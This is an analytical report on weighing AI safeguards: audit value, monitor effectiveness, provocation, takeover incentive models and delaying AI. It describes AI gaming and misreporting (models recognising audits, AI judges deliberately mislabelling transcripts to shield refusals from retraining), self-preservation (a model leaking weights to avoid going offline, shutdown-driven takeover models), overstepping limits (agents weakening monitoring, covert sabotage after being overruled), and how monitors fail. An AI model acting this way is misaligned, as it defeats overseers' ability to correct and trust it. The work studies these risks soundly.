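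### Models that can hide from an audit

A misaligned model might pass an audit because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

If misaligned models could hide well enough that the audit flagged only 10% of them, the same share as of sound models, neither a flag nor a pass would be evidence of whether a model was misaligned. Both thresholds would then be 1%, so the audit could not improve the decision at any credence, and the developer would have to decide as if there had been no audit.

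A developer may not know whether a misaligned model could hide from an audit. At a 1% credence in misalignment, the audit's value is $495 million times the difference between the rates at which it flags misaligned and aligned models, which are 60% and 10% in the original example. If half of misaligned models can hide, the audit flags an average of 35% of them. Its value then halves to $124 million, and the range of credences in which it is useful shrinks to between 0.3% and 1.4%.

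Few studies show what the real flag rates are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which couldn't see the model's inner workings or training data, failed. Even if each team's attempt counts as an independent trial, three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%. With a 10% false alarm rate and a 1% credence in misalignment, an audit would then be worth between $50 million and $440 million. A goal that researchers trained into a model on purpose may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

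Ordinary test scores are even harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. In the second case, misaligned models will pass about as often as aligned ones.

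Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the PyPI incident, an auditor who believed what Mythos 5 wrote about being in a simulation would have judged its intentions too kindly. Anthropic found the contradiction only by comparing the reasoning with the evidence available to the model and with what it then did.

In theory, too, passing a demanding test might not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rate the best setting 0.9 and give 0 to the setting that makes two trains crash. The AI agrees with people about every setting except the crash, which it rates 1. It would pass a test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the settings, but a sufficiently powerful version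 of it would almost certainly choose the crash.

Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings. Cross and colleagues prove that if people don't consider any of these settings perfect, a test has to rule out disagreement on even a single setting to exclude every catastrophic AI. The result concerns what is possible when an AI is extremely good at achieving its goals. It doesn't show how often training produces such an AI, so a developer can't use it to estimate what share of misaligned models an audit would miss. It does suggest limiting how hard an AI optimises, as well as testing it before release.

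Finally, the models that can hide may also be the most dangerous, since hiding from an audit and carrying out a catastrophe both require skill. Suppose half of misaligned models can hide and have a 19% chance of causing the catastrophe, while the other half can't hide and have a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, so the break-even probability without an audit is still 1%. But the audit now catches mostly the less dangerous models. At a credence of 1%, the audit's value falls from $124 million to about $11 million, and an audit that delayed the release by even two days would cost more than it was worth.

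## Estimating how far a safeguard lowers the risk, and whether it provokes the model

An audit can help a developer decide whether to use a safeguard. The safeguard's benefit depends on its effectiveness *e*, the fraction by which it reduces a misaligned model's chance of causing the catastrophe. In the running example, *e* is 50% and the break-even probability is 1%. The break-even probability would fall to 0.6% if *e* were 80%, and rise to 5% if *e* were 10%. A safeguard may also make the model more hostile, and for a large enough catastrophe, that added risk matters far more than the safeguard's financial cost.

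### What tests show about effectiveness

Nobody can measure *e* directly, because that would mean comparing how often misaligned models cause catastrophes with and without the safeguard. Developers instead stage attacks and count how many the safeguard stops.

If a monitor catches 20 staged attacks out of 20, its true catch rate could still be as low as 84%. Staging more attacks would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't show how well the monitor catches attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attempts to copy files out of the company's network but only 20% of attempts to hide flaws in code. If nine in ten of the staged attacks involve copying files, the monitor scores 83%. A misaligned model that knows the monitor's weakness would hide flaws in code, so *e* would be 20%. With the cost and loss of the running example, the break-even probability would be 2.5%,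 instead of the 0.6% implied by the 83% score.

Repairing the monitor and testing it again can widen the gap between its test score and *e*. If a developer adjusts the monitor until it catches every attack in the test, the score reaches 100%, but *e* may have risen only a little.

Models can also interfere with the safeguard, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring. A test that keeps the monitor running throughout misses this risk. If a monitor stops 80% of attacks while it is on, but a misaligned model has a 30% chance of disabling it first, *e* is only 56%. Outsiders have even less evidence for estimating *e*, and METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

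### Layers that fail together

Developers often use several safeguards at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If each monitor misses 20% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, two monitors together miss only 4%. But suppose that 10% of attacks are invisible to every monitor, perhaps because they leave no trace in the logs that all the monitors read. Each monitor still misses 20% in total, but adding more monitors can't bring the combined miss rate below 10%.

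| Number of monitors | Attacks missed if mistakes are independent | Attacks missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

If each monitor costs $0.5 billion, the break-even probability for adding the third is 16% when the monitors' mistakes are independent and 51% when they overlap. The developer can't determine which column applies by testing each monitor separately, because both columns start with the same 20%.

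AI models increasingly monitor other AI models, and a monitor may share the dispositions of the model it watches. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to help with either mass surveillance or experiments designed to distress AI models. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, which it clearly had not. But they also learned from the prompt that the developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

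Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for judges from four other companies. In their written reasoning, some Claude judges acknowledged the refusal but labelled it compliance, because they expected the correct label to train away behaviour they thought was right.

These results show that a second monitor from the same family may add little. Even if two judges' mistakes were independent, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would both be wrong on the same transcript about 70% of the time, compared with about 10% for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The results don't show that the other companies' models are better judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to find morally important and didn't look as hard for subjects that might sway the others.

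Clearer instructions also helped. When the prompt said that any refusal counted as non-compliance, whatever the reason, the Claude judges' rate of wrong labels fell to between 7% and 23%. Several of them often declined to give a label instead. A missing label would be a smaller problem for a developer, who could see that a person needed to read the transcript.

### When the worst catastrophes are the hardest to stop

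Multiplying average effectiveness by average loss overstates a safeguard's benefit if the safeguard works less well against larger catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to be one of two kinds.

| | Loss ($ billions) | Effectiveness | Loss averted ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller catastrophe | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Larger catastrophe | 1,900 | 10% | 190 |
| Average | 1,000 | 45% | 135 |

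The safeguard averts an average of $135 billion per catastrophe. Multiplying the average loss of $1,000 billion by the average effectiveness of 45% gives $450 billion, which overstates the benefit by a factor of 3.3. With the running example's cost and *q*, the break-even probability is 3.7%, but using the $450 billion figure would put it at 1.1%.

This pattern is plausible because a model capable of doing more damage is probably also better at evading safeguards. But the safeguard could instead work better against very large catastrophes, since these may take more steps or more time, giving monitors more chances to notice them. If the two effectiveness figures in the table were swapped, the safeguard would avert $765 billion on average and the break-even probability would be 0.7%.

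The same problem arises when *e* varies with *q*. In the earlier example of models that can hide from an audit, half of misaligned models have a 19% chance of causing the catastrophe and half have a 1% chance. If a safeguard reduces the 19% chance by only 20% and the 1% chance by 80%, its average effectiveness is still 50%, but the break-even probability is 2.2% instead of 1%. A developer should therefore estimate the loss averted for each kind of model and catastrophe before averaging.

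### Provoking a misaligned model

Staged attacks show what share of attempts a safeguard stops, but not whether it causes more of them. Suppose the safeguard increases a misaligned model's harmful attempts by a proportion *k*. A share 1 − *e* of attempts still succeed in getting past it, and there are 1 + *k* times as many attempts. The net effectiveness is therefore:

1 − (1 − *e*)(1 + *k*)

In the running example, a 20% rise in attempts lowers the net effectiveness from 50% to 40% and raises the break-even probability from 1% to 1.25%. A 50% rise lowers the net effectiveness to 25% and raises the break-even probability to 2%. If attempts double, the safeguard stops half of them, which leaves as many as there would have been without it, so the risk doesn't change. If attempts more than double, the safeguard makes a catastrophe more likely.

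In general, a safeguard backfires when *k* exceeds *e* / (1 − *e*).

| Effectiveness | Rise in attempts above which the safeguard backfires |
|---|---|
| 15% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

Weak safeguards are therefore the most likely to backfire. The spot checks in the earlier example were only 15% effective, so they would do more harm than good if they provoked a misaligned model into making 18% more attempts.

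*k* also has an upper limit if the risk depends on whether a model makes one serious attempt. The earlier breakdown of *q* assumed that a misaligned model has a 50% chance of trying. A safeguard can't raise this above 100%, so *k* is at most 1, and a safeguard that halves the chance of success can't increase the overall risk. If the model has only a 5% chance of trying when left alone, *k* could be as high as 19, so provocation is a greater danger with models that would rarely attack unprompted.

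A safeguard might also deter attacks, in which case *k* is negative. If a model makes 20% fewer attempts because it expects the monitor to catch it, the net effectiveness rises to 60% and the break-even falls to 0.8%.

If developers estimate a safeguard's effectiveness, *e*, by comparing real incidents before and after introducing it, the comparison already includes any change in the number of attempts. Adding provocation, *k*, would then count it twice, so they should add *k* separately only when *e* comes from staged attacks.

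### Provoking a sound model

Some models might do no harm if left alone but become hostile if restricted. This calculation counts them as sound because they would not cause the catastrophe without the safeguard. *d* is the chance that the safeguard turns a sound model hostile.

Assume that a model that turns hostile is as dangerous as any other misaligned model facing the same safeguard. The expected loss from provoking a sound model, *h*, is then:

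*h* = *dq*(1 − *e*)*L*

If *d* is 1%, *h* in the running example is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000 billion, or $0.5 billion. A 1% chance of provocation therefore costs as much as the safeguard itself.

The expected loss with the safeguard is now *C* + *pq*(1 − *e*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*h*. Setting this equal to the expected loss without it, *pqL*, gives:

*p\** = (*C* + *h*) / (*eqL* + *h*)

In the running example this is 1 / 50.5, or about 2%, twice the break-even probability without provocation. Under the medical rule, this is like a treatment with a side effect that can make healthy patients ill, which raises the harm to a healthy patient from *C* to *C* + *h*. If the safeguard also led misaligned models, including those it had turned hostile, to attempt 20% more attacks, *h* would rise to $0.6 billion and the break-even to about 2.7%.

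A larger catastrophe reduces the break-even much less when provocation is possible, because the harm from provocation grows along with the benefit of prevention. As *L* increases, the cost *C* becomes negligible and *L* cancels out, which leaves a minimum of:

*d*(1 − *e*) / (*e* + *d*(1 − *e*))

With a 1% chance of provocation and an effectiveness of 50%, this is about 1%.

| Loss | Break-even with no provocation | With *d* = 0.1% | With *d* = 1% |
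|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| $100 trillion | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| $3,300 trillion (all Americans) | 0.0003% | 0.10% | 0.99% |

Suppose a developer thinks that 0.5% of models like this one are misaligned. Out of 1,000 such models, 5 are misaligned, and the safeguard prevents half of the catastrophes they would cause. But it also turns about 10 of the other 995 hostile, and prevents only half of the catastrophes those would cause. The safeguard therefore makes a catastrophe more likely. A more severe catastrophe increases the expected harm the safeguard adds, so severity alone can't justify a safeguard that might provoke the model.

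The minimum depends heavily on how effective the safeguard is. It is 0.1% for a safeguard that is 90% effective, and zero for not building the model, since there is then no model to provoke. When the stakes are very high, a weak safeguard can therefore be worse than either a strong one or none. However, stronger safeguards may also be more likely to provoke the model. If the 90% effective safeguard had a 9% chance of turning a sound model hostile, its minimum would again be about 1%.

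### Why the risk of shutdown might provoke an AI

These formulas leave out why a safeguard would make a model hostile. Saklakov (2026) offers one explanation in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In the paper's setup, an AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it keeps running, with a fixed chance each period that people will shut it down permanently. The AI can instead take over, which brings a one-time penalty and forfeits the current period's reward but lets it run forever afterwards.

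The AI values a reward in the next period 99% as much as the same reward now (a discount factor of 0.99). Running forever, starting now, would be worth 100 units, so a takeover, whose rewards start in the next period, is worth 99 units before subtracting its cost. The value of cooperating depends on the risk of shutdown.

| | Shutdown risk of 0.1% per period | Shutdown risk of 1% per period |
|---|---|---|
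| Value of a takeover before its cost | 99 | 99 |
| Value of cooperating | 91 | 50 |
| Highest takeover cost the AI would accept | 8 | 49 |

An AI with discount factor γ that faces a shutdown risk *s* would give up at most γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *s*)) periods' reward to take over. With γ = 0.99, raising the shutdown risk from 0.1% to 1% increases this maximum from 8 periods' reward to 49.

If nobody would ever shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth 100 units to it, and it would not take over even if it would lose nothing by doing so. In this model, then, the threat of shutdown can turn an otherwise harmless AI hostile, which is the effect *d* measures. This happens only if the AI doesn't care about harming people. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one that would lose an enormous amount by taking over, and such an AI cooperates whatever the risk of shutdown. The effect also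 depends on how patient the AI is. With a discount factor of 0.5, an AI that would lose nothing by taking over would still not do so, even if it faced a 50% risk of shutdown in every period.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes attacking more attractive to the AI. If a takeover can fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI is much less willing to attack.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Highest acceptable cost at 0.1% shutdown risk | Highest acceptable cost at 1% shutdown risk |
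|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 49 |
| 75% | None: it cooperates | 24 |
| 50% | None: it cooperates | None: it cooperates |

At the lower shutdown risk, the AI needs at least a 92% chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile, even if the takeover itself causes it no losses. At the higher risk, it needs at least 51%. The threat of shutdown can still provoke an AI to attempt a takeover, but only if it would probably succeed.

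Many safeguards that raise an AI's risk of shutdown also make a takeover harder. Suppose an AI faces a 0.1% shutdown risk and has a 95% chance of taking over successfully. It would attack even if doing so meant losing up to 3 periods' reward. A developer then adds monitoring that raises the shutdown risk to 1% but halves the chance of a successful takeover. The AI now prefers to cooperate, even though its life expectancy has fallen, because attacking has lost more value than cooperating has. Saklakov notes that sufficiently strong controls could remove the incentive to attack in this way. A safeguard that only raises the shutdown risk would not have this effect.

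The model also treats the risk of shutdown as unrelated to how the AI behaves. A developer who shuts down AIs mainly for misbehaving gives them a reason to behave well, and a cooperative AI would only have to worry about false alarms. Reducing false alarms could therefore make a monitor less likely to provoke the AI, as well as cheaper.

Developers also retire old models for commercial reasons, so a new safeguard may not change an AI's prospects much. Raising the risk of shutdown from zero to 0.1% makes the AI willing to give up 8 periods' reward for a takeover that it would previously have refused even if it had to give up nothing. If the risk is already 1%, adding another 0.1 percentage points raises the amount it would give up only from 49 periods' reward to 51.

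### Conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

Saklakov's AI faces people who follow a fixed policy, whereas Salib and Goldstein treat people and AIs as two players who each respond to what they expect from the other (*AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2026). Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Their argument is about AIs that are at least partly misaligned, can reason strategically, and are about as capable as humans.

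| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and an AI would both be better off leaving each other alone than fighting. But whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only stable outcome is that both attack. Salib and Goldstein count shutting the AI down, retraining it and controlling it completely as attacks by people, so the model covers some of the strongest safeguards.

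The prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that safeguards provoke AIs. In this game the AI attacks even if people leave it alone, so people gain nothing from restraint. If the payoffs are right, *k* and *d* are both zero, and a safeguard is still useful if it makes an attack less likely to succeed.

Salib and Goldstein also consider an assurance game possible, in which each side would rather cooperate if it expects the other to. Provocation matters more in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a safeguard that looks like the start of an attack could lead the AI to attack. Someone who worries about provocation therefore has to argue that the AI would cooperate if people reassured it, which is a more optimistic view of the AI than the prisoner's dilemma assumes.

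Salib and Goldstein doubt that a promise not to delete or reprogram AIs would work. In one version of their model, people honour the promise while still making the AI work mostly for them. The AI gets 1,500 instead of 0, and people get 3,500. The AI obeys because mutual conflict would give it only 1,000. But if the reward for a one-sided attack had been 3,999 instead of 5,000, the promise would fail, because giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave people with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI might also expect people to break their promise later.

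Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Trading is then better than fighting, as long as each side expects the other to keep trading.

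This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. The discount factor has to be above 0.9994 for trade to be worth more than 5,000. A risk of shutdown has the same effect. An AI that doesn't discount the future but faces a 0.1% chance of shutdown before each new trade can expect only about 3,000 from trading, so it would prefer a successful surprise attack. Rights and safeguards can therefore work against each other unless the AI can trust that cooperation will keep it running.

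### Objections to relying on trade

In *44*, a podcast interview with Salib, Filan (2025) points out that both sides might foresee a time when AIs are far more powerful than people. That would give people a reason to attack while they still could, and the AI a reason to attack first. Trade might also bring that time closer by giving the AI more resources. Salib accepts that expecting a war later could start one now, and says people should be "medium worried" about this. He thinks cooperation requires both sides to believe it could continue indefinitely.

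Whether that is possible depends partly on whether people would still have anything to sell. Salib gives the example of a tax lawyer who bills $2,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but it makes sense to pay a slower preparer $300 to do it in an hour, because her half hour is worth $1,000. An AI that is better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason. Filan replies that the wages might be too low to live on, or that explaining the work to people might cost more than doing it. Salib agrees that both could happen.

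Salib and Goldstein also accept that an extremely powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, and that rights could help AIs build up the means to attack. They would withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy, so developers could still monitor AIs and limit how many copies exist. Their proposal changes how an AI might respond to safeguards but doesn't replace the safeguards.

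### Safeguards that threaten less

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) defends a compromise between AI rights and the power to turn an AI off. It responds to critics such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft AI's head Mustafa Suleyman, who worry that legal rights for AIs would make it harder to turn off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon argue that US law already allows reversible restrictions on people for public safety, such as quarantine and pretrial detention. By analogy, the law could permit suspending an AI, even one with a right to continued existence, while keeping its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its current state, but permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

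They also suggest that advanced AIs may cooperate less if people treat them as objects to be deleted at will. Saklakov's model gives a rough estimate of how much reversibility could help. Suppose an AI faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period, but half of the shutdowns are pauses too short to matter. The risk of permanent shutdown is then 0.5% per period, and the AI would give up at most 32 periods' reward to take over, instead of 49. Suspension would protect people as well as deletion if nobody restarted the AI before making it safe. But it weakens the AI's incentive to take over only if the AI expects someone to restart it.

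Another way to discourage attacks is to pay AIs to cooperate, but this is expensive if the AI is risk-neutral. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, explains that a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it to cooperate. The paper therefore proposes training AIs to care much less about each additional dollar as they become richer.

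In the paper's main example, the AI gets a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01*w*) from wealth of *w* dollars, so its utility never exceeds 1, however much it owns. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over, gets nothing if it fails, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. An offer of about $394 would then make it cooperate. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 10,000 times less risk-averse, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million, which could still be a cheap way to get a very capable AI to cooperate.

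Safeguards make such deals cheaper. If monitoring halves the AI's chance of a successful takeover to 25%, the necessary payment falls from $394 to $67. Greater trust also lowers the payment. With the original 50% chance of success, an AI that is 90% sure of being paid would cooperate for $81. But no payment is enough if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, so this approach fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. It also depends on training the AI to be risk-averse, even if other parts of its training have failed.

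### Evidence from experiments

Experiments can estimate *k* only by comparing the same model on the same task with and without the safeguard. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a fictional test in which a model could avoid ten minutes offline by sending its company's secret model weights to an unauthorised outsider. It chose to do this in 24 of 30 runs. That rate alone isn't enough to estimate *k*, because some of those runs might have ended the same way without the threat. The test also concerns going offline, so it isn't evidence of how the model would react to monitoring that left it running.

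Such results can also become outdated. In earlier experiments, some models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown, but Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against misaligned behaviour in those tests.

One of their newer scenarios involves an actual restriction. An AI agent at a fictional research project objects to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project leader overrules it and takes away its permission to post in a discussion channel. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, the model reasoned that it had to intervene subtly because cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably restart the job. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once in 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs.

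The restriction was part of the scenario throughout, so these rates don't show whether it provoked the models. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, and warn that a model's low rate may only mean they didn't find a scenario that would make it behave badly. Still, the example suggests another way a safeguard could backfire. A model that finds open resistance useless might make the same number of harmful attempts but hide them better, which would lower *e* without raising *k*.

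The experiment with AI judges does include a controlled comparison. Mythos Preview mislabelled 28% of transcripts when the prompt said nothing about how the developer would use the labels. The rate rose to 86% when the prompt said that labelling a refusal as non-compliant would discourage such refusals in future models, and was 17% when it said that labelling a transcript as compliant would discourage the behaviour in it. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled 74% of transcripts when the correct label would discourage refusals, compared with 3% when the wrong label would.

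For Mythos Preview, stating the consequence roughly tripled the rate of wrong labels, a *k* of about 2. If attempts to cause a catastrophe rose as much, a safeguard would have to be more than 68% effective to avoid backfiring. But this *k* shouldn't go directly into a break-even calculation, because mislabelling a transcript is far less serious than attacking people, and the transcripts concerned subjects that Claude models care about. It is more useful as a warning about safeguards that rely on AI judges, since the judge's reaction to retraining can weaken the safeguard even if the model under review doesn't react.

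When the judges had an easy way to object, by declining to give a label, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 86% to 4%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 74% to 17%. Even with this option, none of the Claude judges gave the correct label under the original instructions. The developer would therefore get fewer false reassurances, but people would have more transcripts to read.

Even without good estimates of *k* and *d*, a developer can calculate how much a safeguard could provoke a model and still be worthwhile. At a 2% credence in misalignment, the safeguard in the running example is worthwhile if it increases misaligned models' attempts by less than 50%, or if it has less than about a 1% chance of turning an aligned model hostile. If the catastrophe would kill every American, these limits rise only to about 100% and 2%, even though the loss is 3,300 times as large.

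## What published models say about spending on safety, delaying AI and forgoing it

Most of the safeguards considered so far are ones that a single developer can impose on a single model. A society can go further by spending part of its income on making AI safer, delaying advanced AI while safety research catches up, or forgoing advanced AI altogether.

Most published models of these choices calculate a break-even probability that AI causes human extinction. In the terms used here, that probability is *p* times *q*, so dividing it by *q* gives the break-even probability of misalignment. For example, a break-even extinction risk of 1% means a break-even probability of misalignment of 10% if *q* is 10%, or 2% if *q* is 50%. As before, a result above 100% means that the safeguard is never worthwhile.

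### Spending on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If AI is at least that dangerous, similar spending might be reasonable. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

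In his model, people choose what share of their income to spend on safety over ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. His baseline assumptions are:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The rest of a person's life is worth about 120 times a year's consumption, after allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting.
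- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount to spend is 8.3%. If people also care about a future generation as numerous as the present one, it is 29.5%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs but zero in 33.1%, typically because the risk was low and spending would have done little to reduce it.

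The break-even risk is the one at which the first dollar of spending is only just worthwhile. Write *R* for the chance of extinction without any spending. The benefit of the first dollar depends on the effectiveness of a year's GDP (0.5), the number of years (10), the removable share of the risk (0.5), *R* itself and the value of a life (120). Jones's approximate condition for spending nothing is:

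0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × *R* × 120 < 1

This simplifies to 300*R* < 1, so the break-even extinction risk is about 0.33%. The approximation understates how much risk the first dollar removes, because each dollar removes less risk than the one before. Replacing the approximate term, 0.5 × 10 = 5, with the exact one, −10 × ln(0.5) ≈ 6.9, lowers the break-even risk to 0.24%. If *q* is 10%, the corresponding break-even probabilities of misalignment are 3.3% and 2.4%.

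However, this calculation leaves out most of the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. It lowers the chance of extinction by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 years' GDP if each life is valued at 120 years' consumption (the model treats consumption and GDP as the same). The condition for spending nothing also counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years' cost multiplies the break-even extinction risk by ten, to 3.3% by the approximation or 2.4% by the exact term. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best choice would then be to spend nothing. The averages from the 10 million runs are too high for the same reason.

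Safety spending may still be worthwhile, because the baseline is very pessimistic about how much it reduces risk. In the baseline, spending a year's US GDP, about $28 trillion, would lower the risk by only 0.25 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, the government programmes they consider would remove about 28 times as much risk per dollar. At that rate, the break-even extinction risk would be about 0.12%, even counting all ten years' cost. Neither assumption about effectiveness is based on measurements, so the model is more useful for showing what researchers would need to measure than for setting a budget.

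Danial Lashkari points out the same uncertainty in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He rewrites the rule so that the best spending per person is about $100,000 times the percentage by which 1% more spending lowers the risk. Jones suggests this percentage is at least 0.01, and that minimum would justify only $1,000 per person. In the baseline the percentage is 0.275, and the best spending is nearly $14,000 per person.

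Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also doubts the comparison with Covid, because its deaths and costs were much easier to identify. He suggests climate change as another comparison, and puts US spending on preventing it at 0.6% to 1.2%, even though its probabilities are more predictable than AI's. He adds that AI could be catastrophic without killing anyone, for example by concentrating political power, and that surveys of experts about the risk may be biased.

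His most important objection for a break-even calculation is that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops. In that case, safety means giving up some of the benefits of AI as well as spending money.

### Delaying AI

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it will mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the safety that a delay can add. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

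In his simplest model, people without superintelligence have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so they live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately.

Suppose that launching now has a risk *R* of killing everyone, that a year of safety research lowers this risk by a proportion *s*, and that a proportion *m* of people die each year. Waiting a year then has two main effects:

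- It saves a share *sR* of people, on average, from dying in the launch.
- It costs the lives of a share *m*(1 − *R*), who die during the year but would have survived the launch.

Waiting is worthwhile when *sR* is greater than *m*(1 − *R*), which gives:

*R* > *m* / (*s* + *m*)

With *m* at 2.5% and *s* at 20%, the break-even extinction risk is 0.025 / 0.225, or 11%. At that risk, in a world of 8 billion people, a year's delay would prevent an expected 178 million deaths from a failed launch and add the same number of ordinary deaths.

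This formula leaves out the value of the year people live while they wait and the continuous fall in risk. Bostrom's full model includes both and gives a break-even of 9.8%. The table compares the two formulas and shows the optimal wait under the full model.

| Yearly fall in risk | Break-even, simple formula | Break-even, full model | Best wait if the risk is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
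| 1% | 71% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 20% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 11% | 9.8% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Bostrom's table has no row for 20%, so those waits come from his formula. The simple formula gives the same answer as his table on whether to wait in 45 of its 49 cells. The exceptions are one tie and three cells with extreme assumptions, such as a risk that falls by 99% a year. One entry in his table seems to be a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

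The longest waits occur when safety improves at a moderate rate. If research makes little progress, waiting achieves little, and if it makes very fast progress, a short wait is enough.

If *q* is 10%, the risk of extinction can't exceed 10%. If safety improves by 20% a year, a delay is then never worthwhile under the simple formula, even if the AI is certain to be misaligned. If *q* is 50%, a delay is worthwhile when the probability of misalignment is above 22%.

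### How many lives a delay costs

The 2.5% death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. His model's rate is higher because it spreads each person's risk of death evenly over the next 40 years, whereas most people die in old age. With *m* at 0.8%, the break-even risk for waiting one year falls from 11% to 3.7%. The break-even risk would rise again for a longer delay, as the people now alive grew older.

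The best time to launch also varies from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, so waiting is worthwhile for them if the extinction risk is above 0.35%. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 33%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose.

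He also tests other assumptions. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Discounting future years by 3% raises it to 11.3, because the extra centuries of life become less valuable. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and adding a typical degree of risk aversion about length of life raises it to 8.4. These changes don't alter the decision much, but they all assume that a successful launch would almost immediately stop people dying of old age. If new treatments took ten years to reach most patients, a launch would save far fewer of the people who would die during a short delay.

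The timing of the delay matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they deploy it, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favors delaying at that stage, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year at first and 5% a year later. By the simple formula, the break-even risk is 3.4% in the early period and 33% in the later one. Developers should therefore hold back a system with a 20% risk at first, but not once progress has slowed.

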